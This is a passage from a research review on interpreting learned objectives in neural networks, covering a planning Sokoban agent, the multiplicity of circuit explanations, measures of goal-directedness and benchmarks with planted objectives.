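*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) introduced the network. It is convolutional, like the maze network, but also recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. It has three layers of 32 channels and runs through them three times before each move. Nothing in its design simulates the rules of the game or searches through possible moves. Even so, it solves more levels if researchers make it wait at the start, which suggests that it uses the time to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque,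 Quirke and colleagues trained a copy that solved 76.6 per cent of medium-difficulty levels without extra thinking time. Adding six "thinking steps", in which the network saw the opening position repeatedly, raised this by 4.7 percentage points.

### Plans that a probe can read

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own network of this design, which solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. They used a linear probe to predict, from the 32 activations at each square in one layer, whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction. They scored the probe by F1, which penalises both missed pushes and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect probe. In the second layer, it scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. On the raw board, the same probe scored at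 most 0.31, and a larger one that also used the neighbouring squares scored at most 0.42.

The decoded directions form connected paths between boxes and targets when drawn on the board. The paths grow during the first few moves, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these paths. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the long route's direction to the activations at the start of that route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

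| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Agent pushes the box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of the walking levels and 4 to 32 per cent of the pushing levels, depending on the layer. In every successful case the agent still put all the boxes on targets, so the edits changed its route but not the outcome. These results are good evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but they provide little evidence about what the plan is for.

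Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand. On the hardest standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that similar edits changed the direction of a push as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Many of the failed edits would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. They suggest that edits failed because they changed only one square while the activations at other squares still held the old plan. The failures could also mean that the network rejects plans that would make the level unsolvable.

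Decoding a plan is easier than explaining how the network makes it. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, asked teams of AI agents whether and how a trained Sokoban network plans, without giving them access to the published results. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from Bush and colleagues' work. They did better with probes than with edits, and did not discover that the network searches for a plan from both ends.

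### How the network builds a path

In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analysed the weights of the network trained in the 2024 study and worked out much of its algorithm. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels, each of which represents one or more directions of movement. For example, a high activation at a square in a box-right channel means that a box on that square will move right.

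Suppose a box is in square 1 of a corridor and the target is in square 5. The plan needs "right" at squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. Filters that respond directly to the picture mark squares 1 and 4, the two ends of the path. Other filters copy the activation forward from square 1 to square 2 and backward from square 4 to square 3, which completes the path. A weaker set of filters adds turns. Each filter moves the activation by one square, but the network applies such filters in every layer and on every pass, so paths grow by several squares per move.

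When a path runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative. The same filters carry the negative value back along the path, which weakens the path until another direction can take over at an earlier junction. In one 20×20 level, the network extended a path backward from the target into a dead end, then pulled it back and rerouted it around the obstacle. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall.

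Sometimes two directions are active at the same square. Each suppresses the other, and soon only the one that started out stronger is active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box, and within a few moves only one route was still active. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

This competition would be a problem if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network avoids this problem by storing moves more than about ten steps away in separate channels, which do not take part in the competition.

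### Testing the description

To find out how much the plan depends on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, leaving only what they could compute from the previous observation. This cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The 10.5 per cent drop means that the other channels also store something useful.

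Edits to the box-movement channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases. Edits to the agent-movement channels succeeded in only 53.2 per cent, because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The success rate was highest, at 99.7 per cent, for edits to four channels just before the output that hold only the next action. Those edits change the move whatever the agent is pursuing, so a high success rate doesn't show that an edit has changed a representation of a goal.

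The researchers also tested how the agent prunes blocked paths on 512 ordinary levels. They made negative activations positive and checked whether the neighbouring part of the path survived. It survived in 85.1 per cent of cases for the channels that represent distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent for the channels that represent imminent moves, where negative values also have other uses.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of path channels and the same filters for extending paths. Most of them also showed a clear pattern of competition between directions. Training evidently produces this algorithm reliably, but all five networks had the same design and reward, so nobody knows which parts of the algorithm would change under a different reward.

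The researchers also could not label 21 of the channels or explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Rewards that fit every solved level

The network's training reward was 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, −0.1 for every step and 10 for solving the level. If $n_0$ boxes stand on targets at the start and the agent solves the level in $T$ steps, its return without discounting is

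$$G = 10 + (4 - n_0) - 0.1\,T$$

The middle term doesn't depend on how the agent solves the level. The agent may push a box on and off a target five times, but the rewards of 1 and −1 cancel, and every solved episode ends with four boxes on targets. If no box starts on a target, a 30-step solution earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points, whatever order the agent places the boxes in. The box rewards are a case of potential shaping, with the number of boxes on targets as the potential.

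When an agent solves a level, its behaviour can't show whether it values having boxes on targets or only the solution. Even without the 10 points for solving the level, an agent penalised only for its steps would solve it as fast as possible, because solving it ends the episode. The table compares four rewards, without discounting, on a solvable level and on a level where one box is stuck but the other three can still reach targets.

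| Reward | Solvable level | Level with one box stuck |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | Solve it in the fewest steps | Place the other three boxes |
| 10 for solving, −0.1 per step | Solve it in the fewest steps | No preference |
| −0.1 per step only | Solve it in the fewest steps | No preference |
| 1 and −1 for boxes, −0.1 per step | Solve it in the fewest steps | Place the other three boxes |

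A level with a stuck box is therefore a distinguishing level for the box terms. Taufeeque and colleagues report that once the network has made a level unsolvable, it walks in circles until time runs out. If it does this while other boxes could still reach a target, that would count against the idea that it values placed boxes. But they mention this only to explain why they left the circles out of a count, and they don't say what the agent could still have done.

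Even a clear result on such levels wouldn't show the size of each reward term. Rewards of 1 and of 5 for each placed box lead to the same behaviour in both columns. Amin and Singh's method would measure the sizes by offering the agent gambles, but Sokoban has no gambles because every legal push succeeds.

Discounting complicates this a little, because training used a discount factor of 0.97, which makes a box placed early worth more than one placed late. Suppose route A places the first box at step 5 and solves the level at step 42, while route B places it at step 20 and solves the level at step 40, with the second and third boxes placed at the same steps on both routes. Under the full reward, route A is better by about 0.07 points. Without the box terms, route B is better by about 0.23. If an agent kept choosing routes like A, that would be some evidence that it values placed boxes, but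 only if it planned well enough for such small differences to affect its choices.

The actual network makes much bigger mistakes. In levels that it solves only after six thinking steps, it places the first box about four steps too early without them. It is more likely that the network acts before its plan is ready than that it prefers to score the first point early, because the thinking steps fix the mistake without any change to the weights.

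### Looking for the cost of a step

In some respects the activations in the path channels resemble values. They spread out from the targets, become negative at obstacles, and determine which of two directions wins. The full title of *Interpreting learned search* accordingly mentions finding "a transition model and value function" (a transition model represents what each action leads to). The title of the conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, does not mention a value function. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim only "sort of a value function".

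The caution is justified, because the activations don't seem to include the cost of a step. If they were expected returns, a longer path would have lower activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network usually picks the shorter path because both paths grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects the box to the target first and then suppresses the longer one.

They tested this on a level where a box could take a 13-square route or a 7-square route. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving the last two squares of each blank. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When they left three squares blank on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter one.

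On most ordinary levels, a network that compares route lengths would behave the same as one that takes the first route it completes. The edit separates them, and its result favours the second description, although the evidence comes from a single level and from starting activations that no level would produce. A simple extension would make the longer route 20 or 30 squares long, still with two squares blank. If the path channels hold no per-step penalty, the extra length should make no difference. However, activations fade along very long paths, which the researchers attribute to the small grids used in training, and this fading would look much like the effect of a discount.

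The agent's objective may still include a step cost. The network may value short solutions and have a crude but usually effective way of finding them, or it may value any solution and happen to find short ones first. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe. We can learn from the edit how the planner works, but not which pair to prefer.

The step penalty did affect training. The network often walks in a circle before it touches a box, which gives it time to plan but loses 0.1 points per step. Taufeeque and colleagues trained further networks that could also stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often these networks stood still instead of circling. A term in the reward can shape an agent's habits even if no activation represents its value.

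The network that Bush and colleagues studied was trained with a penalty of 0.01 per step, a tenth of the other network's, and it too represents its plans as directions on squares. The probes do not reveal this difference in penalty. The comparison is not controlled, because the two networks also differed in other ways, such as the length of training.

The step cost should show up more clearly in the critic, which has to predict the return. A probe using only each channel's average over the board accounted for 95.2 to 99.5 per cent of the variation in the critic's estimates. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably counts the squares the agent has yet to visit, which would almost fully determine the remaining return. They also looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. So the step cost may enter only the critic's estimate, which the agent doesn't need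 to choose its moves.

In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and say that its learned value function differs from the training reward in "benign" ways. The network does build several possible paths and select among them, which brings it closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition than anything found in the maze network. But it is less clear whether the criterion it selects by is an objective. When two routes are equally good, the weights behind the competition between them happen to favour down over right. If the activations were values, we would have to say that the network slightly prefers pushing boxes down. It is more natural to call this a quirk of the planner, but then the missing step cost might be a quirk of the planner too.

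### Do placed boxes count?

The circuit shows that the plans are routes for moving boxes to targets. The network starts building these routes from both ends, and another channel in the last layer marks the boxes and targets that are not yet matched up.

The circuit as described does not show whether the reward has a term for each box, or how large any of its terms are. Having a path for each box and a record of which boxes are left is consistent with a reward for each placed box, but a network whose only objective was solving the puzzle would need them too.

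Knowing the planning circuit helps explain one strange failure. In one level, the network repeatedly pushes a box onto a target, pushes it off again and replaces it with a second box. This loses points under the training reward, because the +1 for placing a box and the −1 for removing it cancel, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The network plans for each box separately, so the more likely explanation is that both plans lead to the same target and neither takes account of the other. Someone who saw only the behaviour might instead infer a reward for placing boxes with no penalty for removing them.

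The order in which the network places the boxes would be more informative about the box terms, as routes A and B show, but the description doesn't cover it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that predicted the next box with an F1 score of 0.74, but edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Researchers could next ablate the 21 unlabelled channels one at a time and look for any that change the order of the boxes while the network still solves the level. If such a channel exists, they could check whether it favours boxes that the agent can place soon, even when this makes the solution slightly longer.

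Editing the agent's activations could test the box terms more directly. In a solvable level, researchers could write negative activations along every path for one box, as though walls surrounded it, and hold them there. They could then check whether the paths for the other three boxes remain and whether the agent follows them. If those paths faded, the plan for each box would seem to depend on solving the whole level, which would be evidence against the box terms.

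If the paths survived, that alone would be weak evidence, because the filters extend each path locally and might do so under either reward. Researchers would need to make the same edit in reference networks of the same design, some trained with the box terms and some without. The five networks examined so far were all trained with the box terms, so they can't supply the second group. If the two groups responded alike, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and researchers could not tell whether the network values placed boxes, even from a detailed account of how it plans.

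## Whether a network's goal has one correct description

Even a planning circuit as well understood as the Sokoban network's may fit more than one description. To choose between objectives that predict the same behaviour, researchers need evidence from inside the network that favours one of them. If they can describe the same internals in two ways, and each description favours a different objective, the internals do not settle the choice either.

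### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the descriptions that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in each of these circuits with logic gates such as AND and OR. On average, each circuit had 535.8 labellings that were consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations.

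Even a single neuron can fit two descriptions. If its inputs $p$ and $q$ are each 0 or 1 and its activation is $p+q$, the activation can be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts only 0 as "off" will call the neuron an OR gate, because it is on when at least one input is 1. One who counts both 0 and 1 as "off" will call it an AND gate. Either label can be part of a correct procedure for computing XOR, since "$p$ or $q$, but not both" uses both gates. Each additional neuron that allows this choice doubles the number of possible combinations of labels.

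Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could be carrying it out. A mapping assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a group of neurons. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, with a significant decline up to four gates and no clear change after that. The researchers had expected a decline, because a network trained on more tasks may rely on fewer neurons for each one.

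It is hard to say what these counts imply for the mouse. Its network is much larger, so it should have more possible explanations. But a wrong description of the maze network can fail in any of an enormous number of mazes, while a wrong description of an XOR network can fail on only four combinations of inputs.

In all the explanations, the network computes XOR. They differ only in the intermediate steps or where those steps happen. Similarly, two descriptions of the mouse could differ in how the network works out a route, while in both the route leads to the cheese. Competing descriptions prevent a choice between the two goals only if the goal is the cheese in some and the corner in others. Méloux and colleagues didn't study agents, so their counts can't show how often that happens.

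### Two analysts and one language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, so the one they find depends on their method. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the method matters for GPT-2 small and the task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name. Mahale took the options for seven choices from published work, such as how to disable a component and how to score the remaining circuit, and ran the combinations. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many of the model's 156 components take part. The statements imitate the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

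If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, the probability that two of them lead to different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The statements disagreed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. Of the combinations, 41.1 per cent produced the most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 per cent, attributed it to a few components, mainly in the late layers. No single choice was responsible for the disagreement. When Mahale fixed the most influential choice, the method of scoring a circuit, 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed.

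Much of the disagreement arises because the circuits differ in size, from 10 to 10,000 of the 32,491 connections between components. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5 per cent of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes, so the circuits contain real information about the model. But when Mahale also removed size from the statements, so that they named only the layers, 27.1 per cent of equal-sized pairs still disagreed.

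About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and these completed about 51 per cent of the sentences correctly, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. They probably don't explain anything, so some of the conflict is between explanations that a careful analyst would reject. The largest circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time and never led to conflicting statements. However, random circuits of that size didn't either, because so many randomly selected connections touch every component and so lead to the same statement.

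Mahale studied one model and one task, and had to discard 52.3 per cent of the combinations because they produced no circuit. The statements also concern where a behaviour is located. Two analysts could disagree about which layers of a mouse's network process the cheese and still agree that the mouse is seeking it.

### Matches that are too easy to find

To test an algorithm with interchange interventions, researchers must first decide how to translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search considers only rotations of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if researchers may use any reversible translation, however complicated, any algorithm with the same outputs as the network matches it perfectly.

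The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The first assumption means that activations identify the input they came from. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore recover both inputs in a swap, calculate what the algorithm would output, and select activations that make the network output the same thing. This works regardless of how the network itself computes the answer.

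If the cheese is in the corner of every maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both predict the network's moves. With no limit on the translation, both would also score 100 per cent if the maze network meets the assumptions, so we couldn't use the score to choose between them. The network may not meet the assumptions, because it could discard part of the picture.

In practice, too, a flexible translation can match an algorithm to a network that doesn't carry it out. Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as the translation, and the match was 100 per cent accurate on the recipient-naming task even for language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The match failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the sentences used to train the translation, so testing on new inputs exposes at least some false matches.

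Linear translations gave more believable results. In one of the models, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. But networks may store some information non-linearly, and a linear translation would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation should be allowed to get to achieve a better match.

Requiring the translation to be linear does not rule out false matches either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how they arise, which the mouse can illustrate. Suppose one direction in a corner-seeking network's activations depends on which side of the maze the cheese is on, and an unrelated direction makes the mouse turn left or right. A linear translation can combine the two into a single variable. When researchers copy this variable's value from a maze with the cheese on the left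 into another run, the mouse turns left, so the network passes a test for cheese-seeking even though it ordinarily ignores cheese.

Sutter and colleagues deliberately produced such a match in a language model, Pythia-1b. They looked for a variable that would make the model use a plural verb after a feminine subject, as in "the woman are". No competent model follows this rule, but they found a translation under which swaps gave the results expected if Pythia-1b did. The translation had to be slightly more flexible than a rotation, because rotations alone did not consistently produce the match. However, the researchers prove that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

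Their other example is an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping a variable found in this way changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that contained the variable, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, down from 99.1 per cent. Removing two random dimensions made no difference either. This is strong evidence that the model didn't use the variable, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

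Researchers could run the same check on the mouse. If they remove the variable that supposedly holds the cheese's position, a mouse that depends on that variable should lose its way, even in mazes where the cheese is in the corner. A mouse that seeks only the corner should be unaffected. The result would be less clear for the 5×5 mouse, which usually heads for the top right when it doesn't go for the cheese and so might reach the corner anyway.

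### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Another approach is to ask whether two networks work the same way without specifying how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as the same if every network that fits one also fits the other. They can't check every network, so they use a sample.

To test whether two networks, A and B, use the same algorithm, the researchers first identify the components of A that have no effect on its behaviour in the task, and alter them to create a variant that should still use A's algorithm. They then measure how similar two networks are by how well a linear map can predict one's activations from the other's. If A and B use the same algorithm, B and the variant should each be closer to A about half the time. If they use different algorithms, the variant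 should nearly always be closer. The researchers repeat the comparison with A and B swapped.

After $n$ rounds, each with one comparison in either direction, let $s$ be the number of comparisons in which the variant was closer. The score, called congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if the variant is closer in 100 of them, 0.5 if it is closer in 150, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

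Sun and Toneva tried this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the recipient-naming task, where earlier research had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia families, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

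For the mouse, researchers could compare a new network with one reference network that seeks cheese and another that seeks the corner. They would need to know which components each network doesn't use, but wouldn't have to write down an algorithm for either reference network. The test might also be harder with networks trained separately. Sun and Toneva constrained all 100 networks in a group to follow one hand-written original, which may have made them unusually similar.

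A larger problem is that an algorithm isn't an objective. All six algorithms serve the same purpose, yet the sorting and counting networks scored close to 0. A mouse that traces a route back from the cheese and one that explores forward from its own position might also score low, although both seek cheese. Conversely, a cheese-seeking mouse and a gem-seeking mouse might score high if they plan routes the same way. Whether algorithms count as the same also depends on the level of detail. The four sorting algorithms count as one if "sort the list, then check it" is a sufficient description. Sun and Toneva accept this and define an interpretation only relative to a chosen level.

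### Goals with no fixed place in the network

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals are the kind of thing researchers can find inside a network. One reason is that systems with the same goal may implement it in radically different ways, which philosophers call multiple realisability. If so, a researcher who knows what cheese-seeking looks like in a reference network may not recognise it in another.

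To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear classifiers, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a classifier's raw weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear probes both performed at chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals can't be told apart this way.

The probe's chance performance has a simpler explanation if the classifiers had more than one layer. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 have the same effect as weights of −1 and −6, because both pairs multiply the input by 6. Changing only the sign of the 3 reverses every classification. The classification therefore depends on the sign of the product, which a linear probe on the two weights can't determine, for the same reason that it can't compute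 XOR. Multiplying the two weights gives the answer immediately, but in larger networks the weights form matrices, and a non-linear probe might need many more than 1,000 examples to learn to multiply them. If the classifiers had only one layer, their weights would describe the boundary between the two classes directly, and chance performance would be surprising unless the two tasks had similar boundaries.

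A linear classifier is also a poor substitute for a planning agent. It sorts points into two groups rather than acting to bring about an outcome, so its "goal" is just the task it was trained on. A network that moves a mouse through a maze takes a series of actions, and some of its activations track the cheese's location. Researchers can edit those activations and see where the mouse goes, but the classifier experiment has no equivalent test.

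Experiments are needed to find out how much implementations vary. Taufeeque and colleagues examined five Sokoban networks that started from different random weights, and all five developed the same kinds of path channels. The researchers found this similarity by looking at what each channel did. A probe on the raw weights might miss it, because the channels needn't be in the same positions. But all five networks had the same design and reward, so we can't tell from them how much cheese-seeking would vary across designs.

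Rajcic and Søgaard were responding partly to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which trained classifiers on activations rather than weights. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. By analogy with dense and sparse rewards, some versions received a training signal for every token and others for only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier trained on activations from versions tuned on one set of problems could still distinguish sparse from dense training in versions tuned on another set.

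All the versions began with the same weights, so their activations are easier to compare than those of networks trained separately. The result shows that activations can retain traces of training, but it doesn't show what goal any version was pursuing. Xu and Rivera treat training with sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness because an agent with few rewards has to look further ahead. It is unclear whether that reasoning applies to a model whose training signal comes from fewer tokens.

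Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can depend partly on the world outside the agent, a position known as externalism. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, even if she doesn't know they are the same. Similarly, a mouse might be searching for cheese even if it can detect only that something is yellow. In a world where only cheese is yellow, nothing inside the mouse would show that its goal was cheese rather than yellow things.

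For the mouse, though, "reach something yellow" is a good objective, and a more useful one, because it predicts that the mouse would also go to a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues tested a similar question by giving an agent trained on a yellow line the choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The argument is stronger when two descriptions refer to the same thing in every possible environment, as "the Evening Star" and "Venus" do. Researchers then can't use the network's internals to choose between the descriptions, but they could treat the two as one objective without losing any predictions.

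An agent may reach a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings of brain activity in real mice that tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, whichever goal it was approaching. The Heist agent that collects keys may be similar, since its activations rose with each object it collected. A probe for the target could fail on such an agent even if it reached the target every time. A failed probe for cheese therefore counts against "reach the cheese" as the goal only to the extent that cheese-seeking networks usually represent the cheese's position.

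### Choosing between explanations

Méloux and colleagues ask whether it matters that an explanation isn't unique. One could require only that it predict what the network does and help researchers control it, which is how Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search against Makelov and colleagues. By this standard, two explanations that do equally well are equally good, so neither can be used to choose between objectives that predict the same behaviour. But fewer explanations will do equally well if they must also predict what the network does after its activations are edited. For example, if a network moves a mouse through a maze with cheese in the corner, researchers could edit the activations that track the cheese so that they indicate another square. "The mouse goes wherever these activations indicate" and "the mouse goes to the corner regardless" predict different routes after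 the edit.

Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation, such as the circuit with the fewest components. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one. Simplicity may be more useful as a limit on which translations are allowed. Suppose that, with only linear translations, "go to the cheese" reaches an interchange intervention accuracy of 95 per cent and "go to the corner" reaches 60 per cent. Both algorithms had the same amount of freedom, so researchers can compare them without deciding how much extra accuracy would justify a more complicated translation. The cheese algorithm's score could still come from two unrelated directions, as in the addition example.

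Combining several tests would catch some of these cases. The translations that matched untrained language models passed the swap test but failed on new names. The carrying variable in Llama also passed the swap test, but removing it made almost no difference. Méloux and colleagues favour using several criteria, but they did not measure how many of the 45,000 interpretations would meet them.

A tie-break also requires less than a complete explanation, because it only has to compare the objectives researchers have named. They could use Mahale's design to analyse the maze network with every defensible combination of settings, then count how many combinations support each objective over the others. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if at least 80 per cent of the combinations support it, or 95 per cent under the strictest version. The most common statement about GPT-2 reached 41.1 per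 cent.

If 95 per cent of the combinations of settings favoured the cheese, the analyst's choice among them could hardly explain the result. That figure would not be the probability that the mouse seeks cheese, because all the combinations are applied to the same network and may share a fault. Researchers would have to run the procedure on corner-seeking reference networks to see how often it wrongly favours the cheese. The right objective may also be missing from the list, for instance if the mouse seeks both the cheese and the corner.

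### A goal as a prediction or as a cause

What there is to find depends on what a goal is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a measurement. They take a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome much as a reward does, and predict how an agent would act if it pursued $U$ with reliability $\beta$. They then compare this prediction with a random guess among the $k$ available actions:

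$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted one. Suppose cheese is to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives this a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A random guess gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

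MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. If every utility doubles, halving $\beta$ restores the same prediction. The multiplier can be negative because $\beta$ can be too, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for cheese. Potential shaping should also leave the score unchanged, since it changes the value of every action in a given square by the same amount.

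If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, then two rewards that predict the same behaviour in every environment describe the same goal. Under this definition, examining the agent's internals can't show which reward is the correct description, because both are equally correct.

On this view, objectives that agree only on the training levels are still competing hypotheses, because they predict different behaviour elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues measure only the situations the agent meets, and they concede that a spurious goal may predict behaviour well there. In one of their gridworlds, the reward covered several neighbouring squares, and an optimal agent went to the nearest. A utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares made the agent look more goal-directed than the true reward did. Blocking those squares would show whether the agent would go to the others. If researchers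 can't run that test, evidence from inside the network can help them predict the result. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such evidence could be more reliable when the environment changes.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that anyone who follows Dennett must give up on measuring goals objectively, because several attributions may predict behaviour equally well. A goal-directedness score does depend on which outcomes and environments the person measuring chooses. For example, MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. But once those choices are fixed, how well a goal predicts behaviour is a matter of fact.

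The opposing view is that a goal is something inside the agent that causes its behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a research post, calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if its internals can be divided into a goal and a process that optimises for it. The post compares this to the distinction between deterministic and nondeterministic automata, which are simple abstract machines. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next steps, but every such machine has a deterministic equivalent that gives the same outputs, so one has to look at a machine's mechanism to find out which kind it is.

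A commenter replied that the difference between two mechanisms is irrelevant if they behave alike in all situations, and matters only if they match just in the situations tested so far. This seems right for an agent that will never change. But suppose one mouse has stored the sparse corridor reward and another the shaped one, and later training makes both more short-sighted without altering what they have stored. The two rewards give the same gaps in value between actions only at the original discount factor, so if the mice sometimes make mistakes, they could begin to behave differently.

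On the causal view, whether a mouse pursues the sparse or the shaped reward is therefore a real question, at least if its network computes values and uses them to choose, but it could be very hard to answer. The shaped value of each square equals the sparse value plus the distance to the cheese. If a layer represents both the sparse value and the distance linearly, a linear probe can read either set of values from the same activations. Researchers would have to edit those activations to find out which set the network uses to compare actions. If the network computes only the differences in value between actions, neither reward causes its behaviour.

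Looking inside the network doesn't reveal the scale of a reward either. If every activation that represents value doubles and the weights that read those activations halve, the network makes the same choices. If one researcher said that the mouse values the cheese at 10 points and another said 20, nothing in the network would show that either was wrong.

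## What is known about a network after an objective has been planted

Researchers who plant an objective have less to infer than with an ordinary network, because they chose part of the answer themselves. How much less depends on the planting method. A benchmark can compare a recovered objective with a network's internals only if the planting determined those internals. The most common method, training on a chosen reward or chosen examples, barely determines them.

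### Training on a chosen reward

A team that trains an agent on a chosen reward knows that reward and can test some of the agent's behaviour, but that isn't enough to know which objective the agent learned, as the CoinRun agent showed.

Perfect behaviour does not establish how a network works internally. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they added training examples generated by the algorithm they had in mind, which has one intermediate step, BERT's answers became perfect, but its interchange intervention accuracy (the share of activation swaps that change the output as the algorithm predicts) was very low.

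For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, such as "yes if logging is off and the risk is above 70". Each case lists ten facts, and the rule uses one to four of them. The researchers kept only models that got more than 95 per cent of new cases right, so they know which facts the decisions depend on. They wrote the rules as decision trees but do not claim that the models store them that way. A benchmark of this kind can therefore check whether a method names the right facts, but not whether it correctly describes how the model combines them.

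### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool of the same name that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two main kinds of instruction match the two kinds of layer in a transformer. One kind changes the value at each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. The other chooses which positions to look at and averages their values, like an attention layer.

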